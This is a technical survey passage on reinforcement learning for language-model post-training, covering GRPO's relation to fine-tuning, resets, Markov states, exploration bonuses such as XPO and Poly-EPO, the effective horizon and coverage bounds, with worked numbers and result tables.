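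$$\frac{1}{G}\Big( A^+ \sum_{\text{correct } i} \frac{1}{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;+\; A^- \sum_{\text{wrong } i} \frac{1}{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \Big)$$

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to make given texts more probable, and its gradient is also a sum of terms $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. The first half of the formula is therefore weighted supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses. The second half makes the wrong responses less probable, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

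The premises hold in some training runs and fail in others.

| Premise | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The reward is right or wrong | Answer matching, but not reward models, nor the coding problems of Cheng and colleagues, where the score was a fraction of ten tests |
| All tokens in a response share one advantage | GRPO, but not PPO with a value network |
| There is no KL penalty | *DAPO* and probably the run of Cheng and colleagues, but not *DeepSeekMath* |
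| The current model wrote the responses, and no ratio hits a limit | Exactly for the first gradient update on a batch, roughly for the later ones |

So the algebra fairly describes much current training on maths problems, but the name "supervised learning" is more doubtful. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly, and ignore the division by length. Averaged over the model's own samples, training on correct responses with weight 1 follows $\nabla p$. Adding the wrong ones with weight −1 gives $2\nabla p$, and GRPO's weights give $\nabla p / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. All three are policy gradients, and the first is plain REINFORCE with no baseline. Ordinary supervised learning uses a fixed set of texts, whereas here the texts change with every update. Samineni and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their version "on-policy", so the dispute is partly about terminology.

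They also compared the methods in practice. GSM8K is a collection of school maths problems, and in Countdown the model has to combine three or four numbers into a target number. These are the shares of test problems that Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved:

| Training | GSM8K | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.67% | 0.09% |
| GRPO | 78.24% | 71.43% |
| Fine-tuning on correct and wrong responses | 76.37% | 65.89% |
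| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 74.98% | 53.57% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong responses only | 76.04% | 0.00% |

GSM8K scores barely distinguish the methods, since even training only on wrong answers raised the score to 76%. The difference is clearer on Countdown, where GRPO scores well above fine-tuning on correct responses. With the smaller 0.5B model, though, fine-tuning on correct responses scored higher, at 44.01% to GRPO's 37.73%. The two methods therefore seem comparable but not equivalent.

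Samineni and colleagues blame the same modelling choices for the growing length of responses during training. GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so longer wrong answers are penalized less per token. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under both GRPO and fine-tuning that included wrong responses, but not under fine-tuning on correct ones. But a developer can remove the division by length without changing the MDP, so this is a fault in GRPO and not in the choice of states.

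They also suggest that reinforcement learning may only refine abilities the base model already has, but this doesn't follow from the algebra. Hundreds of small policy-gradient steps can move a model far from where it began, and only measurements can show how far.

### What the model gains by sampling

If the transitions are known, it is not obvious why a model should generate responses during training, especially when the reward is learned from human comparisons between responses. A developer could train the policy directly on those comparisons, without a reward model. The reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and generating more text adds none.

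Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods end at the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of preferences and both methods optimise perfectly. They then compared the methods on summarisation, using the Pythia family of language models. Both methods used the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. The online version performed better, and its lead, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data.

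"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" tests six explanations for why reinforcement learning with a learned reward model can outperform training the policy directly on the same preference data. The best-supported explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A network can therefore learn a simple reward model from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search all policies.

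If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when recognising a good summary is as hard as writing one. For two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, because a model that can compute that score must already know the reference. A rival explanation, that extra samples make optimisation easier, has less support, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online stage brought almost no improvement. The evidence comes from one main task and fairly small models, but the predictions were specific and could have failed.

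Known transitions do mean that a reward determines the best policy in principle. If the objective also includes a bonus for varied output, the best probability of response $y$ is

$$\frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(x,y')}}$$

But the sum runs over every possible response, which gives it $10^{84,800}$ terms, and sampling avoids computing them all. When the reward is verifiable, sampling also adds new information, because each sampled response is one that nobody had checked before.

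### Going back to an earlier point in the text

In classical reinforcement learning, episodes begin at the start, so an agent has to make the first fourteen moves again to study the fifteenth. With a language model, a developer can feed any unfinished response back in and continue from there as many times as they like.

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, proves that this can make an exponential difference. In his example the model has a hidden path of $H$ tokens. As long as the text follows the path, the correct next token has a slightly higher probability $p_+$ than the others. After one wrong token, all tokens become equally likely and the text carries no more information about the path. A learner that always starts from the prompt needs at least

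$$\frac{1}{3\,p_+^{\,H-1}}$$

responses to tell apart two paths that differ only in their last token, with a success rate of two in three. Showing the learner the full probabilities at every point of each response would not lower this bound. If the learner can return to prefixes it has already built, it can settle one token at a time by majority vote, and the cost is on the order of $H \log H$ samples.

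With two possible tokens, $p_+ = 0.6$ and a path of 50 tokens, the first learner needs about 25 billion responses. The second recovers the whole path with 95% probability from 17,300 single-token samples.

Returning to a prefix helps here because the model's probabilities contain a clue at every step. The tree with one rewarded leaf has no clues before the end, so the $A^H$ bound still applies.

In practice, resets mainly help with credit assignment, or working out which steps deserved the reward. *VinePPO* (2024) estimates the value of an unfinished solution by completing it several times and averaging the scores. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that the advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it. If 3 completions in 10 succeed before a step and 8 in 10 succeed after it, its advantage is 0.5. VinePPO beat PPO on several mathematical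 tasks, and PPO's value network was little better than chance at ranking possible next steps.

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a more selective way to reset. The model locates the step where its solution went wrong, returns to it and tries several other continuations. This method did better than GRPO, though it depends on how well the model finds its errors.

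Both methods keep the supposedly degenerate MDP, in which the state is the text so far, and still give different tokens different credit. Equal credit is therefore a design choice in GRPO, not a requirement of defining the state this way.

### Whether the text so far is a good state

The full text is always a valid state, but it can preserve distinctions that do not matter. A Sudoku with six blanks can be filled in correctly in 720 orders, which pass through only 64 different boards. If the state is the list of moves, a learner has to discover that many lists produce the same board.

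Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue that this is a major reason why reinforcement learning adds so little to language models. Their first illustration uses a small neural network, rather than a language model, on a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

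The lock has only 1,024 possible combinations, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the failure. The position also shows whether the last action was right, whereas a list of actions shows this only to a learner that already has the combination. The experiment therefore gives the network that sees the position both a better representation and better feedback.

The experiments with language models are more informative, because there the rules are known and the moves determine the board. Yuan and Xie trained Qwen3-4B on Sudoku, on Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) and on Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). After a short supervised warm-up, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. One version of the model saw the initial board and the moves so far, another saw only the current board, and a third saw all the boards and moves. At test time,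 a separate model predicted each new board. These are the average success rates over 128 attempts per puzzle:

| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial board and moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All boards and moves | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Showing the model the board accounts for most of the gain on the two harder games. Removing the history adds another 19 points on Sokoban and 31 on Futoshiki, even though the model then has less information. The model given only the current board also solved 31.6% of harder Sokoban puzzles and 42.6% of harder Futoshiki puzzles, while the moves-only model solved none of either.

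Yuan and Xie attribute the difference mainly to generalisation, since a model that sees boards can treat equivalent histories alike. But one of their checks suggests that credit assignment matters at least as much on Futoshiki. When they replaced the estimated advantages with the true ones for every move, the moves-only model reached 54.8% and the board-only model 64.8%, narrowing the gap from 75 points to 10. These runs also skipped the warm-up, so the change in advantages may not explain all of the narrowing.

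A larger reservation is that Yuan and Xie made the models answer with the next move alone, without written reasoning. They switched reasoning off because Qwen3-4B, when allowed to reason, worked out future boards in its text. A reasoning model can write down a compact state whenever it needs one. The results show how much a model loses when it is not given the state and cannot write it down, a restriction that most training on maths problems does not impose.

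Their theory compares two upper bounds on the final shortfall. Both contain a factor for how much more often the best policy visits a situation than the current policy does. This factor can grow like $A^H$ if the situations are histories, but it can be far smaller if they are states and many histories lead to the same state. In a ten-step episode of the combination lock, only one history reaches the last position in time, so the two factors are equal there and the bounds cannot explain the lock result.

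Predicting the state also adds a term $2H^3\varepsilon_P$ to the bound, where $\varepsilon_P$ is the chance of predicting a wrong next state. The return is at most $H$, so this term alone makes the bound vacuous unless $\varepsilon_P$ is below $1/(2H^2)$. For ten moves, the error rate must be under 0.5%. If each of 16,384 tokens counted as a step, it would have to be under about one in 540 million.

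### Agents that use tools

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run code or edit files, and the results come back as text the model did not write. Appending the model's own tokens is still a known, deterministic step, but the tool's output is neither known in advance nor deterministic. A search engine can change its results overnight, and a test can fail because a server was slow.

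The contextual bandit no longer fits, because the model chooses only how to respond to what the environment returns. If the environment always starts in the same way, the text so far still determines the probabilities of what comes next, but it may leave out facts that matter, such as the contents of a file the agent never opened. An explicit state can supply missing information as well as simplify the history. For a coding agent, Yuan and Xie propose using the current codebase and the latest logs as the state.

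Chance also makes the reward a worse measure of the quality of a decision. Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, each call fails one time in five, and the agent cannot retry. An agent that makes every decision correctly finishes the task only 11% of the time. In a group of 16 such attempts, GRPO would reinforce the successful ones and penalise the others, even though the decisions were the same. In about one group in six, every attempt would fail and the update would be zero. The classical concern with estimating transition probabilities becomes relevant again in this setting.

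Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on such tasks because long plans are harder to produce than to check, but they did not test this.

Whether an algorithm can reset to earlier states depends on the environment in which the agent learns. In the essay *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), Nan Jiang distinguishes a simulator accurate enough to replace the real system from a rough one used only to test the training procedure. An algorithm may use resets in the accurate simulator because the policy learns there before deployment. An algorithm that relies on resets is unsuitable if the agent must learn in the real system. A coding agent in an isolated container is close to the accurate simulator case, since the developer can save and restore the files. An agent that sends real emails or makes real payments cannot return to the state before it acted.

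Exploration can also cause permanent harm when actions are irreversible. An optimistic algorithm gives a bonus to every action it has not tried, including a command to delete a customer's database.

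## Exploration by deliberate search or by sampling from the model

An optimistic algorithm gives extra value to actions it has rarely tried. Language-model training usually doesn't do this. It samples responses from the current policy and scores them. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this *passive exploration* in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, because nothing in the procedure encourages variety. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists the usual additions to the basic policy gradient as a KL penalty, estimated advantages and clipping, none of which rewards the model for trying something new.

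Developers can make the samples more varied by raising the temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the system replaces each token probability $p$ by $p^{1/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more likely, whether or not they are promising. Suppose one token has a probability of 99.9% and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly over 150,000 others. At temperature 1.5, the combined probability of the others rises to about 35%.

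Visit counts cannot identify promising responses either. Almost no text recurs, so a new proof and a string of random characters would get the same exploration bonus. To explore usefully, a learner needs some measure of how similar responses are.

### Random exploration in games

This gap between theory and practice existed before reinforcement learning was applied to language models. PPO and similar methods had already learned to play video games by exploring more or less at random, although random exploration takes exponentially long in the worst case.

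To find out why it worked, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs taken from standard benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. Horizons ranged from 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some games to keep the number of states manageable. They used a program to list every state, which let them compute the theoretical bounds exactly and compare them with training runs. Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 MDPs.

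They also computed each action's value under the random policy, which is the expected return from taking that action and then choosing uniformly at random until the episode ends. Always taking the action with the highest value was optimal in 104 of the MDPs, about two thirds.

| Is acting greedily on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
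| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the MDPs with this property and 29% of those without it.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the property into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). At each step of the episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions $m$ times, finishing each attempt with random actions. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average return and moves on to the next step. With $H$ steps, $A^k$ sequences and $m$ attempts of $H$ moves each, the total number of moves is

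$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The *effective horizon* is the smallest value this exponent can take:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest $m$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It takes the place of the full horizon in the exponent of the worst-case $A^H$ bound.

For example, suppose an episode consists of ten choices between two options, and the score is 1 only if all ten are right. After a right first choice, random choices complete the sequence once in 512 attempts on average, and after a wrong one they never do. The right option therefore has a higher value under the random policy, but GORP cannot identify it until an attempt succeeds. With $k=1$, and counting ties as failures, it needs about 480 attempts per option, which gives $1 + \log_2 480 \approx 9.9$. Looking further ahead lowers this only to about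 9, so the effective horizon is nearly as long as the real one.

If the score is instead the fraction of choices that are right, still given only at the end, partly right attempts also receive some credit. A right first choice then raises the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, and seven attempts per option are enough, so the effective horizon is at most $1 + \log_2 7 \approx 3.8$.

The table compares the resulting bound with four earlier ones. The correlation measures how well each bound orders the MDPs that PPO solved according to how many steps PPO needed. The typical error is the median factor by which the bound differs from that number of steps. The accuracy measures how often each bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds.

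| Bound based on | Correlation | Typical error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | factor of 72 billion | 63% |
| Time for random actions to try every state-action pair | 0.35 | factor of 6.3 million | 72% |
| How far ahead rewards matter for choosing the best action | 0.69 | factor of 110,000 | 75% |
| R-MAX, $SAH$ | 0.26 | factor of 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | factor of 31 | 86% |

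Always predicting success would be right in 61% of cases, so the worst-case bound is almost useless as a predictor. The R-MAX bound is about the right size but ranks the problems poorly, while the reverse is true of the planning-ahead bound. Only the effective horizon does reasonably well on both. The comparison favours it somewhat, since Laidlaw and colleagues noticed the property it is based on in the same 155 MDPs.

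Changing the starting policy gives a more independent test. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO in 82 of the MDPs from policies pretrained on human play or on similar environments. To predict the effect, they let GORP finish its attempts with the pretrained policy instead of random actions. They report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how the number of training steps changed. Three of the four earlier bounds do not depend on the starting policy, and the fourth made very inaccurate predictions. The effective horizon was less accurate for changes to the reward. Across 77 modified gridworlds, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the measured changes for PPO.

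If the starting policy in the ten-choice example with all-or-nothing scoring picks the right option 80% of the time, GORP needs ten attempts per option instead of 480, and the effective horizon falls to at most 4.3. Sampling from a pretrained language model can similarly succeed on problems where uniformly random tokens never would.

The original GORP needs to revisit the same state many times, which randomness in the environment can prevent. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced its averages with a neural network that predicts the return of random play from whatever states the agent reached. The new algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69 of the 155 MDPs in a version of BRIDGE where each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, compared with 96 for PPO and 26 for GORP. The number of steps SQIRL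 needed had a correlation of 0.83 with the number PPO needed. The results suggest that random exploration followed by ordinary prediction explains much of PPO's success, even when states rarely recur.

No one appears to have extended the effective horizon to language models. Computing it exactly requires listing every state. Even with $k=1$, GORP would have to try each of Qwen3's 151,669 tokens at every position. The original measure also ignores generalisation between states, which language-model training depends on.

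### Entropy bonuses

A simple way to encourage exploration is to reward the policy for spreading its probability more evenly. The usual measure is entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Adding a multiple $\alpha$ of the entropy to the objective is standard in games and robotics. In language models it often has little effect or makes results worse. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses.

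An Atari game has around ten actions, and most of them lead to a position from which the agent can still play. Only a few of a language model's 150,000 or so tokens continue a given sentence sensibly, but entropy doesn't depend on which tokens get the probability. Suppose a policy reassigns 1% of its probability. Giving it all to one plausible alternative contributes about 0.046 to the entropy. Spreading it evenly over 150,000 tokens contributes about 0.165, so the entropy bonus from that 1% is more than three times as large when nearly all of it goes to tokens that make no sense.

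The damage accumulates over a response. If each token has a chance $\epsilon$ of derailing the text, a response of $T$ tokens stays on track with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that probability is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 0.03% for 8,192. The formula assumes that the model never recovers from a bad token, which is too pessimistic for a model that can correct itself.

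Huang and colleagues tested the effect of length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different length limits. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, small entropy bonuses helped with a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at 4,096 and above. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, small bonuses helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. The largest bonus, with $\alpha = 0.01$, lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, where the model then solved almost no puzzles.

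Their alternative computes entropy only over the most probable tokens, such as the smallest set that together has 99% of the probability. These are the shares of test problems solved in a single attempt:

| Training | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.04% | 64.12% | 73.52% | 72.38% |
| PPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 56.64% | 63.20% | 73.66% | 72.60% |
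| PPO with restricted entropy bonus | 58.28% | 66.96% | 74.27% | 75.30% |

The restricted bonus improves results by one to three points in every case. In a variant that used a fixed number of tokens, the best number was only two. So some extra variety among options that are already plausible under the model seems useful. But single-attempt accuracy does not show whether training discovered solutions that ordinary sampling would have missed.

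### Optimism without counts

Xie and colleagues proved that passive exploration can fail badly even with only two possible responses. Their example uses online DPO, with both responses in each pair drawn from the current policy. The reference model gives the better response a tiny probability. With constant probability, every policy the algorithm produces then falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8 for

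$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and the reward lies on a fixed scale. That is about 11 rounds for $\beta = 0.04$, 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta = 0.005$. A weaker penalty makes it worthwhile to learn rarer responses, and the proof chooses a reference model that makes the good response correspondingly rare. The theorem establishes that passive exploration can be a severe limit, but not that typical base models are this bad.

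Their remedy, Exploratory Preference Optimization or XPO, draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It then minimises the usual DPO loss plus the term

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ are the responses from the reference model. This pushes probability away from familiar responses, while the preference data discourage moving it to responses known to be bad.

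To see why this is a form of optimism, let $V(x)$ be the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve on prompt $x$. The best policy satisfies

$$V(x) = R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for every response $y$. If we read this equation as an estimate of $V(x)$ from the current policy, lowering the probability of a familiar response raises the estimate. The policy then acts as if better responses exist elsewhere, and sampling from it tests whether they do. XPO therefore needs no visit counts.

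Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, state the guarantee for a simple class of policies. Each response has a list of $d$ numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$, and training adjusts only $d$ weights:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\langle\theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle / \beta\big)$$

If this class contains the best policy, XPO comes within $\varepsilon$ of it after a number of scored responses of order

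$$\frac{d^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This bound depends on neither the vocabulary nor the response length, and it holds even if the reference model almost never writes a good response. But it is still large. Ignoring constants, it is about 79 million with 512 features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, whereas Cheng and colleagues scored 1.64 million responses in their mathematics run.

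The bound also limits only the number of scored responses, not the amount of computation. The optimistic term makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may fail to minimise it, and no one knows whether any efficient algorithm can, even for these simple policies. Foster and colleagues prove lower bounds on computation that depend on the base model's coverage.

In practice, XPO changes one line of the DPO code. Xie and colleagues tried it on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model over three rounds of training. The model scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality, compared with 27.33 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by three or four points. The experiment shows that XPO is practical, but gives little evidence that passive exploration was limiting the model.

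### Novelty in the hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure similarity with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. They average the last layer's states over a response and compress the result to a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. Given the vectors $h_j$ of other responses, the bonus for $h$ is

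$$h^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The bonus is large when $h$ points in a direction that the other responses have hardly covered. If every response had a direction of its own, the bonus would be $1/(\lambda + N)$, with $N$ the visit count, so this extends the idea of counting to responses that are merely similar.

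For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, $\lambda = 1$, and nine earlier responses lie at $(1, 0)$. A tenth response at the same point gets a bonus of 0.1, a response at $(0, 1)$ gets 1, and one at $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets 0.68.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They sampled a large pool of responses and used the bonus to choose a varied subset to check. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this was over 50% more efficient than choosing responses at random on four maths and coding tasks. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, probably because their hidden states are less informative. The bonus also failed to help at temperature 1.5, where incoherent responses can look novel too. Since the model has to sample the whole pool first, the method reduces the number of checks but cannot find a response that sampling missed.

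They then added the bonus to the reward in GRPO, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured Pass@N, the share of problems solved by at least one of $N$ sampled responses. GRPO alone raised Pass@N for small $N$ but lowered it below the original model's for large $N$. With the bonus, Pass@N at large $N$ matched or exceeded the original model's. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, 80 samples from the model trained with the bonus did as well as 256 samples from the model trained with GRPO alone.

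The original model also gave lower probabilities to the responses of the model trained with the bonus, which suggests that training did more than reinforce the original model's usual answers. But much of the benefit comes from keeping variety that GRPO would have destroyed, rather than from finding solutions the original model could not produce. The bonus also compares a response only with others in the current batch, so an approach the model tried many times earlier in training can still count as new.

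### Bonuses for sets of responses

Adding a novelty bonus to the reward has another weakness, which Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, point out. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, $d$ the novelty of a response on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. The advantage of a wrong response is

$$-p + \lambda\,(d - \text{mean of } d)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this is negative whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5. Training then discourages every wrong response, including one that takes a promising new approach but makes a small mistake.

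Poly-EPO instead scores sets of responses. A second language model groups the responses by reasoning strategy, and a set's score is its average reward multiplied by the number of different strategies divided by the number of responses. A set of four responses with two right answers and two strategies scores $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Replacing one wrong response with another that is also wrong but adds a third strategy raises the score to $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. If every response to a prompt is wrong, every set scores zero and the update is zero, as in GRPO, whereas an additive bonus would still reward novelty.

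Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt. On the test problems, the base model outperformed both GRPO and GRPO with an additive bonus when given about 32 or more samples. Poly-EPO improved Pass@N by up to 20%. For much of training, both methods with a novelty reward produced at least one correct response on a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did. This is more direct evidence that passive exploration misses useful solutions, because it concerns what the model finds during training.

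Some of the difference may come from how training distributes its samples, though. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) samples some responses to each prompt first and uses the results to decide how to allocate the rest. Many prompts are easy enough that more samples would teach the model little. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, this reallocation raised Pass@1024 above GRPO's by 6.7 points (two problems) in two training runs and by 13.3 points (four problems) in a third, without any reward for novelty. In the main experiments, the trained models with 3 and 7 billion weights also beat their starting models on the AIME tests. At 1.5 billion weights, the starting model still had the best Pass@N on three of four benchmarks, so better allocation did not always recover what training had lost.

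## Coverage, or what the base model can already produce

With or without a novelty bonus, training begins with responses that the base model writes. The base model's coverage is how much probability it gives to good responses. Several theorems about language models depend on coverage, whereas the classical bounds depend on the number of states.

### Two measures of coverage

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that answers well and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base model. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ makes any response more probable than the base model does:

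$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The *coverage profile*, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Coverage Principle*, is the share of the good policy's responses for which this factor is at least $N$:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi^*}\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right)$$

For both measures, lower values mean better coverage, but the two can differ enormously. Suppose there are 100 prompts, each with one right response that $\pi^*$ always gives. The base model gives that response half the time on 90 of the prompts, 1% of the time on nine, and once in a billion attempts on the last. The last prompt alone makes the coefficient a billion. The profile is 10% at $N=10$ and 1% at $N=1{,}000$, so a developer who draws 1,000 samples per prompt should expect to fail on about one prompt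 in a hundred.

Both measures describe a particular base model, unlike *coverability*, which depends on the best sampling distribution anyone could choose.

### Thirty-four attempts per problem

In Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run, the model attempted a typical problem about 34 times in total. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{34}$.

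| Success rate per attempt | Chance of any success in 34 attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

Until a success occurs, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

The table assumes that the success rate stays fixed, but all the problems share one set of weights, so training on one problem can change the success rate on others. Even if the success rate were 0.01% on every problem, the run's 1.64 million responses would include about 160 successes, and learning from those could help with the rest. If training on other problems raises the success rate on one problem from 0.01% to 1% between its first and second appearance, the chance that its next 16 responses include a success rises from 0.16% to 15%. Training on other problems can also lower the rate, for example by making the model favour a method that fails on that problem.

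### Few scores but many samples

XPO, the optimistic version of DPO, has a bound on the number of scored responses it needs, and this bound doesn't depend on coverage. Foster and colleagues proved that coverage still limits computation. They count scored responses and sampled responses separately, because a score may require a human judge or a long test, while sampling is relatively easy.

In their model, the learner cannot look through the list of possible responses. It can only request samples. A *strong sampling oracle* lets it choose any prompt and any weights $\theta$, and returns a response from $\pi_\theta$ along with that response's features. A *weak sampling oracle* returns only responses from the base model. If rewards range from 0 to $R_{\max}$, the number of samples that any algorithm needs, even with the strong oracle, is roughly

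$$\min\left(C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right)$$

unless it scores a large fraction of all possible responses. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy once the penalty is included.

The exponential appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy moves from the base model. For a right-or-wrong reward and a base success rate $p$, the best policy makes each right response more probable by the factor

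$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

which is close to $1/p$ or $e^{1/\beta}$, whichever is smaller. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exponential is about 72 billion, so for most problems the factor is about $1/p$.

The proof uses one prompt with a single hidden response that earns a high reward but is rarely written by the base model. The learner can search for weights that make this response common, but those weights must point in almost exactly the right direction. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to the right one, so this search takes exponentially many samples. Otherwise, the learner must sample from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts.

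The exact theorem is weaker than the rough formula. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $d$ features, the lower bound is of order

$$\min\left(C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.04$ and 512 features, the last term is about 1.5, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. With 15,625 features or more, the bound can reach about 270,000 samples, ignoring constants.

#### SpannerSampling

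Foster and colleagues also built SpannerSampling, an algorithm that needs few scored responses and whose computation grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient. It draws all its samples from the base model and works in two phases.

In the first phase, the algorithm samples many pairs of responses and computes the difference between the two responses' features in each pair. It scores a pair only if that difference points in a direction that earlier pairs have hardly covered, much as the hidden-state bonus of Tuyls and colleagues favours unfamiliar directions. Eventually few new directions remain, so the number of scored pairs stays bounded no matter how many pairs the algorithm samples.

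In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a linear reward model and samples from an improved policy. It samples by drawing responses from the base model and accepting each one with probability proportional to $e^{\hat R/\beta}$, where $\hat R$ is the estimated reward relative to another base response. If the scored pairs do not cover a direction well, the algorithm sets the estimated difference to zero, because a wrong estimate could make it search for a response that the base model almost never writes. This keeps the number of samples needed to produce one response at about $C_{\text{cov}}$.

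Ignoring constants and some logarithms, with $R_{\max}=1$, the numbers of scored and sampled responses are

$$T_{\text{data}} = \frac{d^2 \log^2(1/\delta)}{\beta \min(\varepsilon, \beta)}, \qquad T_{\text{comp}} = \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{\beta^2}\, T_{\text{data}}^2$$

With 512 features, $\beta=0.04$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee requires 1.5 billion scored responses and more than $10^{21}$ samples, even with perfect coverage, so it is useless for planning a real run. The finished policy also needs about $C_{\text{cov}}$ base-model samples for every response, whereas an ordinarily trained model needs a single sample.

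#### Coverage of single tokens

A response can be extremely rare even if each of its tokens is common. If the base model gives the right token a probability of one half at each of 50 steps, the coverage coefficient for whole responses is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$, while the coefficient for single tokens is only 2.

Foster and colleagues prove that when a version of SpannerSampling returns to unfinished responses, the computation it needs depends on the token coefficient. This resembles the gain from resets that Rege proved. The result assumes that the best policy adjusts every next-token probability through a linear function of known features, so the features of an unfinished response must already indicate how well it can end.

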